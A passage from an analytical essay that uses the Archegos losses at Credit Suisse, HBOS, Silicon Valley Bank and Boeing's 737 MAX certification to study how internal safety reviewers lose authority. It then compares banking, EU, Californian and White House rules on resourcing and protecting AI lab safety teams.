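Credit Risk Management's stated reasons at the time were that Archegos was a "significant relationship" for the business and that a sudden increase in margins could do "irreversible damage" to it. The department was making the kind of argument a sales manager would make, which it was responsible for resisting. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it kept its formal authority but adopted the preferences of the people it was supposed to check.

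In February 2021, the department suggested that Archegos provide another $1 billion. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and asked Archegos for $750 million instead. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which it already had on deposit at Credit Suisse as surplus margin.

That month, software engineers also told the head of the in-business risk team that the ordinary rules for dynamic margining would require another $3 billion from Archegos. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure on to Credit Risk Management. He instead asked for a proposal under gentler rules, which produced the $1.3 billion. This resembles a situation Aghion and Tirole describe, in which a subordinate gains by keeping quiet if an informed boss would probably choose something else. The investigators did not say that he withheld the figure deliberately.

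Archegos had also never missed a payment, and the risk staff cited this record along with its habit of leaving surplus margin at the bank and its general willingness to cooperate. These facts were true, but a good record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the staff thought it equally likely that the client had a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of default in any year. After one year without a default, the probability that the 5 percent figure was right would fall only from 50 percent to 49 percent.

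Archegos ignored the proposal for dynamic margining and cancelled three calls about it in its last five business days. Between March 11 and 19, both risk teams approved its withdrawal of $2.4 billion that its bets had earned. Credit Suisse's contract required it to return this money, but the bank could then have demanded a larger deposit on three days' notice. In the week of March 22, several of the shares that Archegos had bet on fell sharply, and it could not meet its banks' demands for cash.

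### Fewer people and less experience

In January 2017, the risk team inside the US prime services business, which served hedge funds and similar clients, had nine people: two managing directors, four directors and three vice presidents. In January 2021, it had eight: one managing director, four directors, one vice president and two associates. The team was almost the same size, but most of the people with senior titles in 2021 lacked the experience that had been normal in the team a few years earlier.

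The one managing director had never worked in risk before he replaced a head who had died in an accident in February 2020. He had spent 13 years in sales and marketing for the trading desk that handled the swaps. He had looked after Archegos as a client for several years and remained its main contact. He also reported to the executives who ran the trading business.

The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients, which left 24 minutes for each in a 40-hour week with no meetings. In an earlier client services job, the same analyst had handled 15 to 20. The jobs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the bank gave the analyst far more time per client to serve clients than to assess whether they might default.

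Credit Risk Management had lost people too. Of the 94 managing directors in Credit Suisse's risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. The bank filled about 80 percent of the vacancies by promoting its own staff. A director on the European hedge fund team said that his American colleagues were fighting fires with pails of water while other credit teams had hoses.

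The bank was also short of software. A change costing about $150,000 would have stopped margins from shrinking as share prices rose, if clients agreed, but the business side did not pay for it. Credit Risk Management could see the total value of a client's holdings on its own system but not the individual positions, and it had to ask the business side to run any special test. The bank's risk committees received figures that were four to six weeks old.

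These shortages slowed the work and left people with less standing to resist pressure, but they only partly explain the failure. The investigators concluded that the tools and data, whatever their faults, were "unquestionably sufficient" to reveal an outsized risk. By August 2020, the staff knew that Archegos was more than three times over its crash limit. More analysts might have described the danger in greater detail, but senior risk officers would still have had to tell a valuable client's bankers that the trading must stop.

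Credit Suisse already had both of the arrangements that people debate for AI safety teams. One risk team sat with the traders, knew the positions and reported to the head of the business. The other was independent but depended on the first for detailed information, and the credit analyst's email shows that he no longer considered the first team reliable. An AI lab that moved its safety reviewers out of the research organisation, reversing what OpenAI did in 2026, would have the same problem unless the reviewers could examine the models without the researchers' help.

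### What the investigation ruled out

The investigators found no fraud, other illegal conduct or ill intent by the bank's staff, though they thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions elsewhere. They also found that Credit Suisse had suitable controls. The systems at its British subsidiaries had detected the breaches, despite some people's suspicion that recording American trades there had hidden the danger.

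The investigators also did not say how much money a firmer risk department would have saved. An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of the loss if everything else had stayed the same. But Archegos might have moved to another bank, which would have been even better for Credit Suisse, or been unable to pay and collapsed earlier.

The bank's directors commissioned the Paul, Weiss report, so it may be gentler on the bank's leaders than on its middle managers. American rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on the risks in the subsidiaries that held the swaps. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, points out that the Paul, Weiss report does not discuss that duty or who was responsible for it.

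Credit Suisse removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported. Risk staff were among those who lost their jobs. The bank also began introducing a rule that staff must tell the executive board about any breach that lasts more than five days. If that rule had been in force in 2020 and the bank had applied it to Archegos, the executive board would have learned of the client about 11 months earlier.

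### HBOS and the low status of its risk staff

Credit Suisse's risk function had weakened over time, but the one at HBOS, a British bank formed by a merger in 2001 and rescued during the financial crisis, was weak from the start. A parliamentary commission called the weakness at HBOS "a matter of design, not accident" (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013).

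HBOS gave its divisions considerable independence, and each division's executives dominated decisions about how much credit risk to take. The group's risk staff had low status beside them. Bright Law's *Case study* quotes the commission's description of successive heads of group risk as "fatally weakened". The corporate division lost about £25 billion on its loans from 2008 to 2011, a fifth of what it had lent. Lending in Australia and Ireland lost another £14.5 billion, and the treasury division lost £7.2 billion. The commission concluded that these losses would have made the bank insolvent even without the crisis in funding markets.

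The retail division was an exception. Its lending was mostly mortgages, where HBOS led the UK market with a share of about 20 percent, according to the Bank of England. Several senior managers and central risk staff had worked in retail banking, so they understood the division's business and challenged it more often, and the division was more willing to listen. The commission traced the worst losses to the three divisions that the centre had challenged least. This fits the theory that a veto depends on knowledge. But lending to property developers is also riskier than lending to homeowners, so losses could have differed greatly even with equally good oversight.

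Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told the commission that risk and compliance staff had faced threatening behaviour. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Moore saw a conflict of interest in reporting to executives who were responsible for growth, and wanted risk officers to report to non-executive directors instead. He added that the non-executives he had dealt with on risk committees generally lacked the expertise for this role. Risk officers would therefore have reported to more independent people, who might not have understood their concerns.

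The reason for Moore's departure is disputed. Kamakura, a risk management company that republished his 2009 memo, concluded that the bank had ignored a warning and punished Moore for giving it. The accounting firm KPMG found that HBOS had not removed him for being too robust in his job, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Moore's account is not the only evidence that the risk function was weak. In December 2004, the UK's financial regulator found that group risk still lacked the necessary influence over the business, despite some improvements.

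### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed on March 10, 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of the previous year. The vacancy probably explains less of the failure than the timing suggests, though it received a lot of attention afterward.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review, reports that SVB and its supervisors concluded early in 2022 that the chief risk officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. In February, the chief executive told the supervisors that he intended to replace the officer. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), the officer stepped down on April 29 and moved into an advisory role. A committee of senior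 risk officers ran the department during the search for a successor, which lasted until December. In August, many of the committee's members were new and still assessing the basics.

Federal rules required the bank to have a suitably experienced chief risk officer. Supervisors could have cited the bank for a violation but chose not to because it was actively looking for someone. This was a reasonable view of the bank's intentions, but the bank still lacked a suitable officer and had no deadline for hiring one.

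The main danger began long before the vacancy. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term securities that would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same review says the bank had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

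In April 2022, the bank dealt with the breach by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. In the model, this made the deposits a better match for the long-term securities. As a simplified example, suppose a rise in interest rates costs a bank $6 billion on its securities, and its model includes a $2 billion gain from continuing to hold cheap deposits. The measured loss is $4 billion. If the bank assumes that the deposits will stay twice as long, the gain becomes about $4 billion and the measured loss falls to $2 billion. As with the milder crash test at Credit Suisse, the change does not reduce the actual danger.

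The bank also started removing its protection against rising interest rates in March 2022, while the risk officer was still in the post, and finished in July, when the post was vacant. An experienced officer might have fought the July removal, but would have had to argue against executives whose pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. The bank's financial risk team had tended, since before the vacancy, to collaborate with the business instead of challenging it.

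The chief risk officer's post was formally well protected. According to Fortune, the officer reported to the board's risk committee, which also hired, evaluated and dismissed the officer. The committee included the chief executive and the heads of the board's other committees. This arrangement was close to what Moore had wanted at HBOS, but it did not prevent years of breaches. Reporting directly to the board can't do much if the officer lacks experience, or if the directors hear about a breach and do not act.

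The Federal Reserve wrote this account, which is partly about its own failings, and now describes the work as expedited and limited in scope. It has hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct another review, according to its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. By July 2026, Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that questioned whether the new review was worth the money.

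### Whether strong risk officers prevent losses

Investigators chose these three banks because they had lost large amounts of money. Other banks may have had equally junior risk teams and flexible limits without suffering such losses, but no one commissions reports of that length on them. Comparing many banks would avoid this problem but raise another, because cautious banks may be the ones that choose strong risk officers.

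Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them cautious and half aggressive. Each cautious bank has a 10 percent chance of a large loss and each aggressive bank a 30 percent chance, regardless of how strong its risk officer is. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the aggressive ones have a strong risk officer. On average, seven of the 50 banks with strong officers will suffer a large loss, compared with 13 of the 50 with weak ones. Strong officers appear to cut the number of large losses almost in half, although in this example they have no effect.

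Researchers can reduce the problem by following each bank over time and checking whether its losses fall after it strengthens its risk function. This removes the effect of any constant difference between banks. But if a bank hires a better risk officer just as it becomes more cautious, the new caution could explain the improvement. The method can also make stronger controls look less effective than they are, because banks often strengthen them when they are already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank recruited risk officers with large-bank experience in 2022 and failed the next year. Credit Suisse created its new committee after the Malachite loss and then suffered a far larger one. In a simple before-and-after comparison, both cases would look like evidence against stronger controls.

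A rule that forces banks above a certain size to appoint a risk officer would make a better test, because those banks would not be choosing whether to have one. Researchers could compare banks just above the threshold with banks just below it. But such thresholds usually bring several requirements at once. When Silicon Valley Bank grew past $100 billion in assets, it faced new rules on its cash reserves, stress tests and risk officer, so a study would struggle to separate their effects.

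Several banks had Archegos as a client when it collapsed, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its other banks charged higher margins and adjusted them as its positions changed. Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street rivals. The client was the same, so it can't explain the difference, and slowness in ending the contracts probably doesn't either, because Credit Suisse believed it was among the first to send a notice of default. The comparison is good evidence that stricter terms limit losses. We would need an equally detailed look inside the other banks to tell whether their terms were stricter because their risk officers had more authority or because their traders were more careful.

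## Boeing's in-house safety engineers and the 737 MAX schedule

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing employees had approved much of the aircraft's design on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Like the risk officers at Credit Suisse, they worked for the company that would profit from their approval, but they also exercised some of the FAA's authority.

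### How delegated certification works

Boeing cannot sell a new type of airliner in the United States until the FAA certifies the design. The agency doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. Under the current system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company, which picks employees to examine designs, witness tests and decide whether each item complies with the FAA's rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, is harsh in tone but quotes Boeing's emails and meeting records at length.

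Boeing chose, paid and supervised the representatives. Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers, each of whom dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that people used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make, and that this check was gone. The new system also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would get fewer questions.

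The FAA is supposed to review the riskiest and most novel features itself. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, or about one for every 62 Boeing representatives. That office at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that too.

On paper, this system is a veto with a hold default, because the aircraft stays on the ground until someone finds that it complies with the rules. But the representatives' formal task was to judge compliance, and a compliant design can still be dangerous.

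### Airbus, Southwest and the countdown clock

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. The next month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he expected Boeing to develop a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for an entirely new aircraft.

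The larger engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. It moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In December 2011, it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each plane it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options for 191 more planes, so the requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

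By January 2020, the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. The most it could have owed Southwest was about 2 percent of that. On cost alone, accepting simulator training would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than about two percentage points. The true threshold was higher because the training requirement might also have led other airlines to buy fewer planes. But a manager would have been weighing a payment specified in a contract against a crash that might never happen.

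Senior Boeing officials also had a clock in their conference room counting down to the first power-up and the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called it an "excitement generator", but acknowledged that it also reminded people of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

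In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 working hours from the tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken existing functions. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours on an engineering simulator. Two thousand hours is about a year's work for one person, a tiny saving on a $3 billion programme. The House committee cites the cut as an example of cost pressure but does not link it to the fault in MCAS.

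### Proposals and warnings inside Boeing

In 2013, an engineer proposed giving the MAX a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the plane's speed as a check on the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Management refused because of the cost and because the FAA might then have required simulator training. This is the clearest case of the training target keeping a safety feature off the aircraft, though it is unclear whether the indicator would have prevented the crashes.

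In 2012, Boeing also sketched an indicator to tell pilots when MCAS had failed to activate, but instead of building it, the company added the warning to an existing alert. The indicator might not have helped in the two crashes, because in both MCAS activated when it should not have. A human factors expert told the committee that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it did to the aircraft.

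At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to use the name MCAS internally but to tell outsiders that it was an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. According to the minutes, if Boeing emphasised a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but left out the part of the record about how to describe it to outsiders.

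Some representatives raised concerns. In 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor at a time, although each plane had two. In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing needed the change to meet an FAA requirement on how the plane behaves close to a stall. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

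Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot. A representative raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor data, but colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted those concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The representative did not tell the FAA. Repeated activation and faulty sensor data were both central to the crashes more than two years later.

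In 2017, some foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 opposed it and talked one airline out of it. That March, he had written to colleagues about the prospect of such training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." These airlines were asking for the training themselves, so Boeing's resistance went beyond avoiding a legal requirement.

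### The 2016 survey of representatives

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Thirty-nine percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had known about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

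The House committee describes the 39 percent figure inconsistently. It says in one passage that these representatives "perceived" pressure, in another that they perceived "potential" pressure, and in a third that they "had experienced" it. An engineer who thinks pressure could arise may not have experienced any. The figure also covers only those who responded. If 500 of the 1,500 representatives had responded and nobody else felt pressured, the 39 percent would be 195 people, or 13 percent of the whole group.

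Even 13 percent would be worrying, because one representative may be the only person checking a system. But the survey covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. The 2013 minutes are better evidence that it did, because they record both the commercial reason for the decision and a representative's agreement.

### Which failures independence might have prevented

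In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew about it, but none of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

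Teal told the committee that he had not known about this test when he approved the redesign of MCAS. He also said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. This resembles the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, since Teal could have refused the redesign but lacked the facts that might have led him to.

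The FAA had similar communication gaps. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the office that decided on pilot training. The office that oversaw Boeing's delegated work learned about the redesign only after the first crash. More independent representatives would not have fixed poor communication between FAA offices.

The FAA also had much more information after the first crash and still let the MAX fly. In December 2018, its staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the FAA concluded in a draft review that Boeing had complied with the rules when it certified MCAS.

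These officials may have felt pressure from industry even though Boeing did not pay them. The FAA surveyed its aviation safety staff from October 2019 to February 2020. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents believed that external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed responded, so the true share may be quite different. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

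The table shows, for each main failure, how strong the evidence of commercial pressure is and whether more independent representatives would probably have helped.

| Failure | Evidence of commercial pressure | Would independence have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing told outsiders that MCAS was part of an older system | Strong | Probably |
| Boeing refused the synthetic airspeed indicator | Strong | Probably not, since managers made the decision |
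| MCAS relied on one sensor | Indirect | Perhaps, if representatives could object to a design that complied |
| Representatives did not report the slow pilot response | Indirect | Perhaps, with a duty to report |
| FAA training staff did not know about the redesign | Weak | Only if representatives had told them directly |
| The FAA let the MAX fly after the first crash | Unclear | No, since the FAA made the decision |

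Representatives also sometimes failed to act when the rules gave them clear grounds to do so. In August 2017, Boeing found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. The FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but it was part of the certified design, so Boeing had to deliver planes with a working one. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault.

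Several things had to go right before a representative's doubts could change the aircraft. Suppose representatives notice 80 percent of serious faults and report a quarter of those to the FAA. If half of the reports reach the right office, and that office insists on a change in half of those cases, the FAA corrects five faults in every 100. If the representatives become independent enough to report every fault they notice, the FAA corrects 20, four times as many, but 80 still remain.

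Commercial pressure best explains how Boeing described MCAS and why it resisted simulator training. It explains less about the failure to report the pilot test result, since engineers can also overlook a result that seems settled or that no rule requires them to report. Independent representatives would have been most useful if they had also had a duty to report such results and the right to object to a design that met the rules but that they considered unsafe.

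### The 2020 law and the 2024 review

FAA rules had long required Boeing to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting the representatives' work. After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to a Senate Commerce Committee statement, the law strengthened the FAA's oversight and put the agency in charge of the representatives. "In charge" is a loose description, because they remained on Boeing's payroll. The law also ordered an independent review of how manufacturers of large airliners handled delegated work.

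In 2021, Boeing moved the administration of its delegated work away from its design engineers and business units. In 2022, it appointed an ombudsperson whom the representatives, by then called unit members, could ask for advice. The review that Congress had ordered began in March 2023. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews, for the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024.

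The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

Boeing could still retaliate against engineers through decisions about pay and furloughs (temporary layoffs). A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could take part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said their leaders had treated them differently, or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it, after they raised concerns about interference. Managers could also investigate safety reports about their own part of the company, which made some employees afraid to submit reports.

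Some employees told the panel they had not received an expected raise after voicing safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. Both statements could be true. A small raise is harder to recognise as interference than a threat in an email, because a manager can give many reasons for it and the engineer may never learn the real one.

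The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its findings do not show how common retaliation was. Some interviewees also said Boeing's legal staff had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its measures to protect the unit members were working, but the company provided none. Boeing had therefore changed the reporting lines without measuring whether the engineers were freer to refuse an approval.

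Boeing's executives had only a small direct financial incentive to prioritize product safety, which accounted for about 4 percent of their annual bonuses for 2022. The company told CNN that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but that "there is more work to do", according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

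The FAA's expert panel also found problems at the FAA that protecting engineers from Boeing's managers would not solve. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the agency's own oversight team, without consulting either. Experienced people were also leaving both Boeing and the FAA. A unit member who refuses an approval needs somebody at the FAA who understands the objection and will defend it.

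The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days. In September 2024, the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Completing them would not by itself prove that the engineers had become more independent. The FAA could test this by comparing the later pay, assignments and promotions of unit members who refused approvals with those of similar colleagues who did not, and by counting how often managers at Boeing or the FAA overruled the refusals.

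## Rules that protect a safety function's money, staff and time

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of Boeing's in-house engineers, but Boeing's managers could still influence those engineers' pay. Rules for banks and AI companies have similar gaps. A safety reviewer needs money, compute, staff, time and a reporting line outside the product business, and most rules protect only some of these. Even the protections that exist do little unless somebody outside line management checks compliance and the company loses something by breaking the rules.

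### The Basel principles for banks

Banking has the oldest and most detailed model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) is the latest edition of the principles for running a bank that supervisors from many countries have agreed on.

Under these principles, a large bank should have a chief risk officer who runs no revenue-earning business, reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and can meet them without executives present. The board or committee approves the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants a more agreeable risk officer therefore has to persuade the directors and then answer to the supervisor.

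The risk department should also have enough staff who know the bank's products, and no business line they oversee should set their pay. Under the principles, a bank should assess whether its risk staff have the tools and expertise to measure a new product's risks before offering it. If adequate risk processes are not in place, the product should wait, so a shortage of risk staff or software can be a reason for delay. The principles set no minimum review time.

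According to a footnote, some banks let risk officers on the loan approval committee block a loan but not approve one, because officers would find it awkward to criticise a loan they had approved. A safety head at an AI lab who signs off on every launch would have the same difficulty criticising those launches later.

National supervisors check compliance through examinations and interviews. They should be able to change a bank's practices or leadership and impose sanctions. But the principles are guidelines that each country adapts, and the Basel Committee does not assess whether countries have adopted them, although it does this for its formal standards.

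The principles can't make the officer or the directors act on what they know, as Silicon Valley Bank's years of limit breaches showed.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause harm on a very large scale. Companies can sign a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties. The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers compute, money, staff, reporting lines and time.

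The Code requires a company's top management to oversee the resources given to the people who manage risk, including staff, money, information and compute. The teams that test models must have "adequate compute budgets", with enough for long, parallel and repeated runs. But the Code gives no amounts, so labs that use 1 percent and 10 percent of their compute on safety could both call their budgets adequate.

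The Code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as an example, though not a fixed minimum, of an appropriate period for most risks and test methods. That is more than twice the nine days reported for GPT-4o, but it also has to cover designing the tests and analysing the results. If a team spends ten of the 20 days running 2,000 trials a day, it has an 86 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

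The Code makes the executives who run research and products responsible for managing the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not run research or product development, monitors them and is responsible for risk assessments. A board committee oversees this arrangement, and an audit function reports to the board on whether it works.

OpenAI has signed the Code, but its 2026 reorganisation fits this model poorly. Mark Chen and Mia Glaese could be responsible for managing risks in their own research, but OpenAI would need another executive as the independent monitor, because both of them run research. The Code allows other arrangements, since following this model only creates a presumption that a company has divided its responsibilities properly.

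The Code also has a hold rule, which covers development and internal use as well as release. A company may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests. Denying reviewers resources usually makes approval easier, but under this rule it should make approval harder, because the margin has to account for the weaker testing. However, the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, which weakens the rule.

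A company must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that describes the access and resources the company's internal testers had. This may be the Code's most useful provision for protecting reviewers, because the office could compare testers' working days and computing hours across companies and ask the one with the lowest figures to explain them. However, a company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after launch. The interim report it must provide has to justify the launch but does not have to describe the testers' resources.

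### Enforcement of the Code in late 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the model rules began on time.

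The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

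These penalties are for breaking the act, not the Code. If a lab gave its reviewers ten days instead of 20, the Commission would probably still have to show that the lab had assessed its model inadequately. The shorter review would be useful evidence of this, but not enough on its own.

Labs also have little official guidance on what level of resources is enough. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting these provisions, focuses on how companies should divide responsibilities, because that is where clarification is most needed. It analyses the duty to provide resources in less depth.

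The AI Office has its own resource problem. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that the office's staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and expected the rules to cover about five to 15 companies. That would be roughly seven to 20 people per company, compared with the 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

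### California's SB 53

California relies mainly on disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that greater transparency can advance accountability. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and what internal governance controls they use, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The law does not specify how much compute, staff or time developers must give their reviewers, or whom those reviewers should report to.

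The law can still give force to a company's own rules, because a large developer can be penalized for not following its published framework. A lab whose framework promises reviewers 20 business days breaks the law if it gives them nine, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the framework promised only "sufficient time". Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

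California's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). An analysis by a California Assembly committee shows that lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum per violation. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to change a launch date at a company that size, though the publicity might.

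SB 53 gives safety staff more direct protection if they report a danger. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once they make an initial case, the company has to disprove it, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. But the court can award only an injunction and legal fees. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the provision, according to the committee's analysis, so an outside tester under contract has less protection than an employee doing the same work. The provision also doesn't help a team whose budget shrinks if no one was punished for speaking up.

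### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

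The companies agreed that by December 31, each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

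None of these dated commitments sets a budget, staffing level or review period. A company could form a three-person team, put it under the head of product and still meet the first deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic already had people doing this work, so the commitment may change little at either company.

The auditors could add more, because they might notice that a safety team has too few people or too little compute. But each company hires its own auditor, and the audits have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report two years later and still have met every date in the agreement. The companies also face no legal penalty for missing a date. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves".

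Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. A binding version would need to specify what auditors must examine, and a useful start would be which resources reviewers requested and which they received.

### Amodei's proposals

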